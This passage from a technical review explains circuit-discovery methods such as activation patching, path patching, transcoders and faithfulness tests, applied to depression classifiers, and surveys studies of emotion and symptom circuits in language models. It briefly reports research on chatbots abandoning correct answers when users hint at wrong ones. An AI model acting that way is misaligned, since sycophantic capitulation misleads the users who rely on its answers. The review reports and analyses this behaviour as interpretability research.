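2. Write minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the property under study.
3. Choose a number that measures the output.
4. Patch components one at a time to see which ones affect that number.
5. Trace the connections between the components that matter.
6. Run the resulting circuit on its own, on new texts.

### Minimal pairs

"Detecting depression" is too broad a behaviour to trace, because many weak cues can contribute to the score. It would be better to trace how the classifier gives a higher score when writers describe their own sleep problem than when they describe someone else's.

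"I can't sleep" and "My brother can't sleep" are a risky pair for this because the second text is a word longer, so the positions don't line up. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text, handles unequal lengths by copying activations position by position until the shorter text ends, which here would replace the activation for "brother" with the one for "can". It is safer to mention the brother in both texts and change a single word, as in the first of these invented pairs.

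| Property | Clean text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencer | My brother called. I still can't sleep. | My brother called. He still can't sleep. |
| Negation | I'm now having trouble sleeping. | I'm not having trouble sleeping. |
| Time | I barely slept this month. | I barely slept that month. |
| Absolutist word | I always let people down. | I often let people down. |
| Symptom | I still can't sleep. | I still can't swim. |

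The choice of pair determines which parts of a circuit patching can find, because patching reveals only components that behave differently on the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates the ones that deal with the language. Similarly, the experiencer pair can show how a classifier links a sleep problem to the writer, but not how it recognises the problem, since "can't sleep" appears in both texts. The symptom pair can show how the classifier recognises the problem, but not how it links the problem to the writer.

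The sentences in a pair can also differ in more ways than the researchers intended. The experiencer pair removes an "I", so it would also pick up a head that only counts first-person pronouns. "He knows I can't sleep" and "I know he can't sleep" avoid this problem because each contains one "I" and one "he". A study would need both kinds of pair, probably a few hundred in all, with varied symptoms and sentence structures.

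Before patching, the researchers should check that the classifier scores the two texts differently. If it scores the brother's insomnia the same as the writer's, there is no difference in behaviour to trace, which would be worth reporting. A difference on the absolutist pair would show only that the classifier uses a linguistic marker, not that it recognises a symptom.

### The output measure

For a yes-or-no classifier, the natural measure is the margin, which is the logit for "depressed" minus the logit for the other class. Probabilities work less well because they flatten out near 0 and 1. Raising the margin from 1 to 2 raises the probability of "depressed" from 0.73 to 0.88, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. For a model that predicts a PHQ-9 total, the predicted total can serve as the measure.

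A prompted model answers with a digit, so its circuit will also include the components that turn a judgement into "1" or "0". Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence that models answering multiple-choice questions first choose an option and then convert it to a letter. Probes could decode the winning option soon after the model had processed the last option, but could decode the output letter only later. Swapping the meanings of "1" and "0" in half the prompts would help separate the judgement about symptoms from the choice of digit.

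### Patching one head

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Suppose we use the experiencer pair, with these invented numbers:

- On the clean text ("I still can't sleep"), the margin is 2.0, which is a probability of 0.88.
- On the altered text ("He still can't sleep"), the margin is −0.5, a probability of 0.38.
- We run the altered text again but replace the output of one attention head with its output on the clean text. The margin is now 0.75.

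The recovery is the share of the original gap that the patch restores:

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (0.75 + 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 1.25 / 2.5 = 50%

Restoring this head alone therefore closes half the gap. Recoveries from different heads need not add up to 100%, so the head isn't necessarily responsible for half the gap. A second head could also recover 50%, and patching both together might still recover only 50% if they carry the same information.

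Patching can also go the other way, from the altered run into the clean one. Suppose this lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.5, only 20% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising and the first denoising. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

Restoring and damaging a component can give different results because of how components combine. If either of two heads can supply the information that the writer is the one who can't sleep, restoring one head works, but damaging one does little because the other still functions. If the classifier needs two signals together, damaging either one has a large effect, but restoring only one does little. For example, the classifier might raise the score only when it detects both a sleep problem and the writer as the person who has it. If the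 altered text were a recipe, which has neither signal, restoring one alone would not raise the score. The experiencer pair avoids this problem because the sleep problem is present in both runs.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one position and layer. In the worked case, patching the position of "He" before the first layer must recover 100%, because nothing else differs. Patching the first token after the last layer must also recover 100% if the classification head reads only that token. Patching the layers and positions in between shows where the information travels, and researchers can then patch individual heads and MLPs there.

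### A faster estimate

The smaller version of BERT has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Patching each of them at every position of a 60-token text takes 9,360 runs, or almost 1.9 million for 200 pairs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each text and one backward pass, the calculation that finds how sensitive the margin is to each activation:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_altered) · g

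Here *a* is a component's activation and *g* is the gradient measured in the altered run, which is the rate at which the margin changes as that activation changes. If a head's output were a single number that rose from 0.2 to 1.2, and the gradient were 0.9, the estimate would be 0.9. The true effect in the worked example is 1.25, so the estimate would be too low but still useful for ranking the head.

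The method assumes that the margin changes linearly, which is sometimes badly wrong. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways it misses important components. When a head already gives almost all its attention to one word, a tiny change has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero even if a full patch would move the attention elsewhere. This could easily happen to a head that moves information about who can't sleep, since it may attend almost entirely to the subject of the sentence. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out.

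A common improvement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that one version located circuits best on average. They scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, where 0 is best. Random circuits scored about 0.7. On a simple task about names, integrated gradients scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it scored 0.22 or 0.37 depending on the version, and plain attribution patching did slightly better at 0.18. Judging whether someone is depressed is probably more like the science questions, so researchers shouldn't expect near-perfect scores.

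Attribution patching is therefore best for making a shortlist. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes estimating every head's effect, flagging the estimates that look unreliable, and correcting only those with a calculation that takes more compute. In a model as small as BERT, researchers could simply patch the top few dozen components exactly, along with a random sample of the rest to check whether the shortlist left out any important ones.

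### Tracing the connections

A circuit includes both the important components and how they affect each other. Path patching tests these effects by changing what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, fills in a missing name. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary".

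They worked backwards from the output. Three heads had a strong, direct positive effect on it by attending to "Mary" and copying the name. The researchers then looked for heads that affected where those three attended, and found four that reduced their attention to "John". Earlier heads detected that "John" had appeared twice. The finished circuit had 26 attention heads in seven groups, and its main steps amount to finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other.

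A circuit for the experiencer pair might also have three parts. One head could copy information about the subject to the position of "sleep", an MLP there could combine the two into "the writer has insomnia", and a later head could carry the result to the first token. Ordinary patching would show that all three matter, but it couldn't distinguish this chain from a circuit where the first head affects the score directly and the MLP only amplifies that effect. Path patching could distinguish them by changing only what the first head sends to the MLP.

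Researchers then have to work out what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that software increasingly finds circuits automatically, but explaining them still largely requires people. An explanation should predict how a part behaves in sentences that weren't used to find it. If the first head identifies whose sleep is at issue, for example, it should attend to "my sister" or "Tom" in new sentences. The head may also do other things, since Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single attention head can do several unrelated things.

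### Feature circuits

A circuit can also consist of features instead of whole heads and MLPs, which makes its parts easier to name. Many recent feature circuits use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features, so it describes what the MLP does, not just what an activation contains.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds such circuits for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It runs the model on one text, then fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they took. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of what came before it, so the library can calculate exactly how much every earlier feature contributed. The result is a graph from the input words through the features to the output. Users prune weak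 connections, group similar features, and change individual features to test their interpretation. A graph for "I still can't sleep" might contain a path from "can't" and "sleep" through an insomnia feature to the answer "1".

Holding attention fixed is a serious limitation when studying a depression classifier. The graph could show that information about the writer reached the position of "sleep", but not why the head attended to "I" instead of "brother", which is mainly what the experiencer pair is meant to reveal. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce and have no interpretation. Researchers would therefore still need to patch attention heads on minimal pairs.

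The library explains next-token predictions, so it suits a prompted model better than a BERT classifier, for which researchers would have to train transcoders and adapt the output. Fine-tuned generative models are less of a problem, but transcoders trained on the original model may miss what fine-tuning changed. Tan, Xue and colleagues addressed this in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* by fine-tuning only the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B on medical data and then updating its existing transcoders, which took less than a thousandth of the resources needed to train new ones. The model's diagnostic accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 50.8% before fine-tuning and 50.1% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights.

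They report that the model linked symptoms to diseases both directly and through longer chains of intermediate medical concepts, although they identified the correct and incorrect reasoning features by hand in only ten cases. In a depression classifier, "can't sleep" could likewise raise the score both directly and through a representation of the writer's insomnia. But freezing the attention layers would also prevent the classifier from learning new ways to attend to the person who has the symptom.

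### Testing the circuit on its own

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three properties, which Rai and colleagues define in their review.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate it as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where *m* is the average margin, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. To continue the invented example, suppose that ablation means substituting activations from the altered text. Ablating everything then gives −0.5. If the circuit alone gives 1.6, its faithfulness is (1.6 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 84%.

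*Completeness* means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tests this by ablating the circuit and running the rest of the model. If the rest of the classifier can still tell the writer's insomnia from the brother's, the circuit is missing something. Wang and colleagues removed the same components from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Their circuit failed the most demanding versions of this stricter test.

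*Minimality* means that every component in the circuit is needed. This can be hard to combine with faithfulness. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes 79 attention heads that kept about 60% of the full model's margin, while a random set of about the same size kept almost none. An expanded set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. A circuit that large may be accurate, but a clinician could not follow it as an explanation.

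Faithfulness above 100% is a warning, because it means that the circuit leaves out components that counteract the ones it includes. In a depression classifier, these might be components that lower the score when a symptom appears in a quotation or a denial. A circuit without them would flag more people than the classifier does. Mueller and colleagues distinguish between finding components that improve performance and finding all components that affect it, and only the second would be adequate here.

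An average can also hide failures on individual texts. A circuit that scores 160% on half the texts and 8% on the other half still averages 84%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a wide spread in the scores of the circuit for names, which matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences. Researchers should therefore report the full distribution of scores across texts.

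The final test needs texts that weren't used to find the circuit, including new symptoms, new sentence structures and real posts. A change that seems trivial to a reader can greatly affect a circuit's score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), attribution patching on two-person sentences found a circuit for names that scored a poor 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

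### Encoders and long posts

Most of this experience comes from generative models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), for example, bases its advice on models in which each word can draw only on earlier words. In these models, the activations for "My brother called" are the same in both runs of the experiencer pair because the changed word comes later, so researchers can ignore those positions. In BERT, words can also draw on later words, so every position can differ after the first layer. Researchers have to patch every position because the circuit could pass through "brother" or even the full stop.

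The search also depends on how the classifier combines many tokens into one score. If it uses only the first token's final vector, the search should concentrate on the heads that write to that token. If it averages the vectors of all the tokens, as some classifiers do, each position affects the score directly, but a 10-token sentence about insomnia in a 400-token post gets only 2.5% of the weight. Standard BERT classifiers pass the first token's vector through a small extra layer before calculating the logits, so the contributions of individual components don't add up exactly to the margin.

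Long posts create a bigger problem because they may contain several signs of depression. If someone who can't sleep also mentions guilt, exhaustion and crying, changing the sentence about sleep barely affects the score. When the margin falls only from 2.0 to 1.9, a random fluctuation of 0.05 looks like a recovery of 50%. Placing each pair in an otherwise neutral post can solve this, and moving the pair around within the post tests whether the circuit works at different distances. Altering all the evidence together can also help, but it makes it harder to tell which symptom a component responds to.

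Causal head gating (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) needs no minimal pairs. It multiplies each attention head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers to keep the model's performance high. It does this twice, first favouring values near 1 and then favouring values near 0. Heads that stay near 1 both times help with the task, heads that stay near 0 both times interfere with it, and heads that move from near 1 to near 0 are irrelevant. Nam and colleagues designed the method for next-token prediction, but it could probably use a classifier's training labels instead. It would then find heads that help predict the labels of real posts, including any heads that rely on a shortcut, so researchers would still need minimal pairs to find out what the heads do.

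Circuits are harder to specify in ALBERT, the model that Ghanadian and colleagues used for their suicide-risk classifiers, because all its layers share the same weights. Head 3 in layer 2 and head 3 in layer 9 are the same head applied at different stages. The head may do different jobs at each stage because its input differs, so a circuit has to specify the stage as well as the head. Patching an activation at one stage works as usual, but deleting the head's weights would remove it from every layer and could make it look far more important than it is at any single stage.

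### New circuits or reused ones?

Fine-tuning might build a new circuit for depression, or it might connect the classification head to existing circuits, such as those for negation or for identifying who a sentence is about. Reuse seems likely because labelled datasets are small compared with the text used for pretraining. It would also be convenient, since a circuit in the pretrained model might appear in every classifier built on it.

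In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show how to test this by studying why chatbots abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of these changes, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. They then replaced the weights that control these heads' attention and output with the corresponding weights from the model before it was fine-tuned into a chatbot. The chatbot still abandoned correct answers about as often, so fine-tuning had not created the behaviour by changing those weights.

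The same test would work on a depression classifier. Researchers could find the circuit, return its heads to their pretrained weights, and run the minimal pairs again. If the margins hardly change, fine-tuning probably reused those heads. If the gap between the writer and the brother disappears, fine-tuning changed something essential in them. The test is limited, as Gupta and colleagues note, because a restored head still receives its input from the fine-tuned layers around it. Training a simple probe on the pretrained model and patching the same heads there would provide a second check.

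### When several circuits fit

More than one circuit can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. Larger networks are harder to search exhaustively, but Nam and colleagues also found sets of heads in Llama models that had little overlap and could each do the same task.

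*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains the problem with an even simpler network. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two single-component circuits are the same size and each leaves out half the mechanism. The solution is to change one component and compare how the circuit and the network respond. If the input is 1 and researchers set A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components responds as the network does to every such change.

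A clinician may not care which attention heads a circuit uses if every circuit that fits the depression classifier links the symptom to the writer, but the difference would matter a great deal if one circuit did this and another only counted uses of "I". Researchers should repeat the search with different methods and starting points, then test each circuit they find on sentence pairs that distinguish these two behaviors, such as "He knows I can't sleep" and "I know he can't sleep".

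Training on several tasks may also help. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, networks that learned more logical operations at once, up to four, had fewer valid explanations. A classifier trained to score each symptom separately might likewise have fewer valid explanations than one trained on a single label, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues show that a circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's performance. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they replaced activations with ones from another sentence instead of an average over many sentences. The result also changed substantially when they calculated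 a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging first.

These choices partly define the task. Setting a component to zero removes everything it contributes, including basic information such as word order. Substituting its activation from the altered text removes only what differs between the texts. For the experiencer pair, substitution finds components that help the classifier distinguish the writer from the brother, while zeroing also finds components it needs to process any English sentence. The effect of using an average instead depends on which posts are averaged. An average over posts by healthy people removes signs of depression, but an average over a collection in which half the writers are depressed leaves some of those signs in place.

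Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the ablation that matches their question before they see any scores, and by reporting results from at least one alternative. For minimal pairs, the natural default is to substitute activations from the altered text. If a circuit scores 84% with that method and 30% with average activations, the researchers should find out what information was lost by averaging before they call the circuit faithful.

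### Backup components

Some components become active only when others fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copied "Mary" to the output, other heads took over the copying. A researcher who ablated one of the main heads would therefore underestimate its importance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating an important head would still show an effect, but only about 30% of the true one.

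In depression classifiers, other heads may be especially likely to compensate for a damaged one, because a long post often contains several signs that lead to the same score. Patching in both directions helps, since restoring a head can reveal an effect that was hidden when the head was damaged. Ablating the main head and its suspected backups together also helps. Path patching is a further check, because it can hold the later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate.

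### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit may also change when researchers repeat the search on slightly different texts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this in three models on three standard tasks. They drew 100 random resamples of each data set, used each one to search for a circuit, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. This index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits that each have 20 connections and share 14 score 14/26, or 0.54.

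The average overlap was 0.56 for resampled data and about 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Changing the search method's settings sometimes had a much larger effect, with one circuit overlapping the typical one by only 0.07. Circuits were less stable in the two larger models than in GPT-2 Small. The instability could well be worse for judging depression from a post, which lacks the clear right answers these tasks had.

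They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if it averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For depression, resampling writers instead of posts would make sense, since posts by the same person share a style. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked well. A depression study could similarly keep only the connections that appear in, say, 90% of the resamples, then measure the smaller circuit's faithfulness on new writers. If faithfulness fell from 84% to 40%, much of the original circuit's apparent success would have depended on connections that change from sample to sample.

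## What is known about circuits for emotion and symptoms

Researchers have looked for the mechanisms of emotion in general-purpose language models. Some experiments study how a model infers what someone feels from a text (reading), and others study how the model's own output takes on an emotion (expressing). Depression detection is a reading task. Given "I've ruined everything", a detector has to infer that the writer feels guilty, while a circuit for expressing guilt would help a model write that sentence. The two tasks may share components, but a chatbot that replies calmly to a despairing message also has to keep the emotion it reads separate from the emotion it expresses.

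### Reading an emotion

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how models read emotion. It used 6,800 short descriptions of events, whose writers had labelled their own feelings with one of 13 options, such as "fear" for "A housemate came at me with a knife". Ten models with one to 14 billion parameters had to name the emotion as the next word. Their answers matched the writer's label about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% by chance.

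The researchers then analysed only the texts on which model and writer agreed, at least 2,700 for each model. This is reasonable for studying a mechanism when it works, but a depression study that did the same would explain only the cases the classifier detects, and clinicians may care more about the ones it misses.

Probes on the last token of the prompt improved up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. To test whether these layers mattered, the researchers patched activations at the last token from a text about one emotion into a text about another, and checked whether the answer changed to the first text's emotion. Patching attention outputs worked only in the middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B), and patching MLP outputs worked slightly later. The pattern was similar in all ten models. When the task was to repeat the first word of a text, the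 final layers mattered most, so the middle layers are not the most important ones for every task.

Layer 9 is also where the last token of Llama 3.2 1B first attends to emotionally important words. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers gathers emotional information from the text and that the MLPs then process it. This is a plausible but coarse outline of a circuit. The main patches replaced the entire attention output of five neighbouring layers at a time, and each layer has 32 heads. Tak and colleagues also patched only the end of the prompt. If the model had already computed at "knife" that the writer was afraid, layers 9 to 11 would only copy that result to the end of the prompt.

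The depth at which emotion appears may also vary more between models than these results suggest. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) computed vectors for many emotions in two open models and checked at every layer whether the vectors differed mainly by how pleasant the emotion was. This pattern was strong in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and collapsed towards the end, while in Apertus-8B it was absent early and emerged in the middle layers. A search for emotion circuits in a depression classifier should therefore cover every layer.

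### Blame, guilt and sadness

Tak and colleagues also tested whether models infer emotions in the way appraisal theory describes. In this theory, people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation. One such evaluation, or appraisal, is self-agency, the sense of having caused an event. Someone who loses a job may feel sad if the company closed, but guilty if their own mistake was the cause. Self-agency is relevant to depression because excessive guilt is a symptom.

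The writers of the event descriptions had rated their appraisals, and the researchers trained a probe to predict each rating from the activations. The probe's weights give a vector, *v*, for the appraisal. Appraisals overlap, so they removed the part of each vector that the other appraisal vectors could reproduce:

z = v − Pv

*Pv* is that shared part. For example, if the self-agency vector were (3, 4) and the only other vector, for pleasantness, were (1, 0), *Pv* would be (3, 0) and *z* would be (0, 4). Adding *z* to an activation raises self-agency without moving the activation along the pleasantness vector, and subtracting *z* lowers self-agency.

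The researchers open with the contrast between guilt and sadness, but their main experiments changed two other appraisals, pleasantness and other-agency (the sense that someone else caused the event). At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, raising other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride. The same changes gave psychologically implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. The results reported for raising both appraisals together are inconsistent. According to the main text, this produced pride and no joy, but according to a figure caption, it produced joy. Joy fits the theory better, because pride goes with having caused the event oneself.

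These results show that the appraisal directions can change the model's answer, but not that the model first represents who is to blame and then derives guilt from that. The vectors for appraisals and emotions partly align in the early and middle layers, so adding "pleasantness" may partly amount to adding "joy". The researchers acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions. A depression study could test whether blame is represented first with pairs such as "The firm failed and I lost my job" and "I failed and the firm lost my job", though more natural pairs would be better. Patching only the self-agency component should change a rating of guilt but not a rating of insomnia.

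### A few heads that respond to emotion

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, narrowed the search from layers to individual attention heads. They wrote 600 minimal pairs covering six emotions, such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same text with "rotten" in place of "delicious". They patched one head at a time at the final token and kept those that recovered more than 5% of the difference in the output. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much they attended to content words in 200 dialogues. This left 4 heads in Gemma 3 4B, 10 in Qwen3 4B and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B.

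To test the heads, they increased each one's attention to the content words it already attended to most. On a benchmark of long dialogues with ten emotions, this raised Gemma's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every emotion equal weight, from 52.3 to 59.9. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered it to 45.6 on average. Strengthening the selected heads also improved performance on Reddit comments, including on emotions that the minimal pairs did not cover. Strengthening more heads eventually made performance worse. These results suggest that a small number of heads carry much of the emotional evidence to the answer.

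A similar search would be computationally feasible in a depression classifier, but it would need different pairs. Delicious and rotten cakes differ in how pleasant they are, so a head that encoded only "good" or "bad" could pass the test. A depression detector also has to distinguish low mood from anger and anxiety.

The ranking is also a problem because Tang and colleagues excluded pronouns from the content words. A head that attends to "I" or "she" to establish whose emotion it is would rank low and could easily drop out. The minimal pairs would probably not have found such a head anyway, since the same person has the feeling in both texts. A detector needs such heads to tell a writer's insomnia from a sister's.

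### Whose emotion?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They then averaged its activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, similar to the symptom vectors of Zhu and colleagues but without most of the shared component.

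In each of 16 short scenarios, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When the text referred back to one of them, for example with "her" for a calm friend, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model therefore seems to retrieve the right emotion for each person, which is the kind of binding that symptom detection requires. But the test was small, and it was fairly easy because the scenarios named the emotions. The researchers also only observed the activations, so it remains unknown which heads retrieve the emotion.

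They then created dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had different emotions, and computed separate vectors for each emotion from each speaker's turns. The vector for the human's anger during the human's turns was very similar to the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. Both were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the anger of whoever was not speaking. Replacing the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. Claude thus seems to have one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another for the listener's.

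A detector could still confuse the writer's emotions with those of someone the writer describes. The directions for the present speaker resembled those from the third-person stories, so much the same vector can respond to a speaker's own sadness and to a character's. In a calm writer's post about a despairing sister, the despair vector's activation might be high at "she" and low at "I". A detector that averaged the activation over the whole post would count the sister's despair as evidence about the writer.

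Sometimes the vector doesn't reflect the feelings of anyone in the text. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the user still expressed only relief. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. Such a signal could help detect danger, but it would be a misleading measure of the writer's mood.

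At the end of a prompt, it can also be hard to tell the emotion a model has read from the emotion it is about to express. The activity of the emotion vectors just before Claude replied predicted the emotion of its reply better (r = 0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). In eight prompts where a suitable reply would differ in emotion from the message, activity at the two positions correlated at only 0.11. Researchers who read a chatbot's activations just before it answers a distressed user may therefore be measuring the warmth of the coming reply.

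### Expressing an emotion

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* presents the most detailed candidate circuits for expressing emotions. The researchers wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, which gave 480 events described without emotion words. They told Llama 3.2 3B to respond to every event with each of six emotions, so the model had to react angrily to a successful product launch, for example. For each event, they subtracted the average activation across the six emotions from the activation for each emotion. This removed most of what was specific to the event and left a direction for each emotion.

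They then ranked the neurons in each MLP by how strongly they pushed the activation along that direction, and the attention heads by how far the activation fell when each was removed. Removing the top two to four neurons in every layer caused a steep drop, and removing many more added comparatively little. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. The final circuit for each emotion contained 560 neurons and heads across all layers. Circuits for different emotions overlapped by about 6% in their neurons and 45% in their heads, which suggests that the heads carry general emotional information and the neurons are more specific.

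To make the model express an emotion without being told to, the researchers took each circuit component's typical change for that emotion and added it to that component. Another language model judged whether the style of the reply matched the emotion. It matched in 99.65% of cases, compared with 91.22% when the researchers steered with the emotion's direction. The table also shows results for sadness and for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers doubled the strength of the circuit intervention.

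| Method | Llama, all six emotions | Llama, sadness | Qwen, all six emotions | Qwen, sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the emotion | 98.96% | 99.79% | 91.67% | 87.29% |
| Steering | 91.22% | 96.04% | 32.52% | 4.90% |
| Changing the circuit | 99.65% | 100% | 66.18% | 56.66% |

In Llama, changing the circuit worked only slightly better than asking the model for the emotion, but the result is useful as evidence that these components are enough to produce the emotional style. In Qwen, changing the circuit worked much better than steering but much worse than asking. The researchers suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions, since steering worked for happiness and surprise but failed for the other four emotions.

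The evidence about Qwen's heads is also weak. Removing one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129 points on average. For five of the six emotions, that was a larger drop than removing the top-ranked head caused. As more heads were removed, the selected heads did prove more important than random ones, and the selected neurons were far more important than random ones throughout. So the neurons probably matter in both models, while Qwen's heads may matter partly because removing any head disrupts the network.

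These are circuits in a looser sense than the GPT-2 circuit for completing names. The researchers measured how much each layer affects the final emotional state, but they didn't trace which heads act on which neurons. They also didn't run the circuits with the rest of the model ablated, so it is unknown how faithfully the circuits reproduce the full model's behavior.

The design also limits what researchers can learn from the circuits about how the model recognizes emotion in text. The model had to sound angry about both good and bad news, and the subtraction removed most of the news's remaining influence. A circuit for recognizing emotion has to depend on what happened and to whom. Some of the same neurons might still be involved. Researchers could test this by ablating the sadness neurons while the model classifies other people's posts as sad or not, then comparing the drop in accuracy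 with the drop from ablating the anger neurons.

### Symptoms that activate one another

*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to depression itself. It uses the network theory of mental disorders, which holds that symptoms cause one another. For example, guilt can lower someone's mood, low mood can bring hopelessness, and hopelessness can deepen the guilt, so the symptoms can persist after the original trigger has gone. The researchers looked for an equivalent of this cycle in twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

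They first needed a feature for each symptom. An ordinary sparse autoencoder might not learn these, so they used a supervised one, which reserves its first twelve features for twelve symptoms. Its training loss also includes a classification error, which penalises a reserved feature for being active on sentences without its symptom or inactive on sentences with it. The autoencoder's input is the average activation over a whole sentence. Six features represent symptoms of depression (depressed mood, low self-esteem, negativity bias, guilt, risk-aversion and self-harm) and six represent symptoms of mania (manic mood, grandiosity, positivity bias, lack of remorse, risk-seeking and hostility).

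Some training sentences analysed or denied a symptom and did not count as examples of it, which is a sensible way to discourage features from responding to the topic alone. On new text, the features became more active as the symptom became more intense. However, language models wrote all the sentences, and the researchers discarded those on which the models' labels disagreed. The features might do much worse on real posts, where a symptom is often ambiguous.

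To see how the symptoms interact, the researchers had each model answer 30 questions, such as "Do you generally have low self-esteem?", in each of 50 rounds. For each question, the model saw only its previous answers to the other 29. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers steered a single symptom in the answers to the four questions most closely related to it. They did not steer in the last 25 rounds.

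Steering one depressive symptom gradually activated the others, and many stayed active through the remaining 25 rounds. Symptoms of mania activated one another in the same way, but the links between the two groups were much weaker. A statistical method for inferring causes from time series gave the same two clusters. Symptoms also spread and persisted more in larger models.

These links run through the text, not between heads or neurons, because each symptom affects the next round only through the answers the model has written. A model that answers "I feel worthless" after reading 29 gloomy answers may just be matching their tone. The study therefore shows that models have learned which symptoms go together, but it hasn't located the components responsible.

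Lee and colleagues discuss three alternative explanations. They accept that the models are matching patterns in their training data, but see this as compatible with their account. Their main reason for rejecting the idea that the models are playing a depressed character is that "persona" is too vague a concept to test. But that vagueness isn't evidence against the explanation, and a model imitating a depressed person would plausibly behave just as these models do.

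The third explanation is that models are keeping their answers coherent. The researchers tested this by comparing histories in which one symptom was strongly active with others in which several were active, keeping total activation similar. They then told the models to respond normally. Larger models had more difficulty doing so when several symptoms were active than when one was. The researchers argue that coherence would have the opposite effect, because answers about a single symptom should be more coherent.

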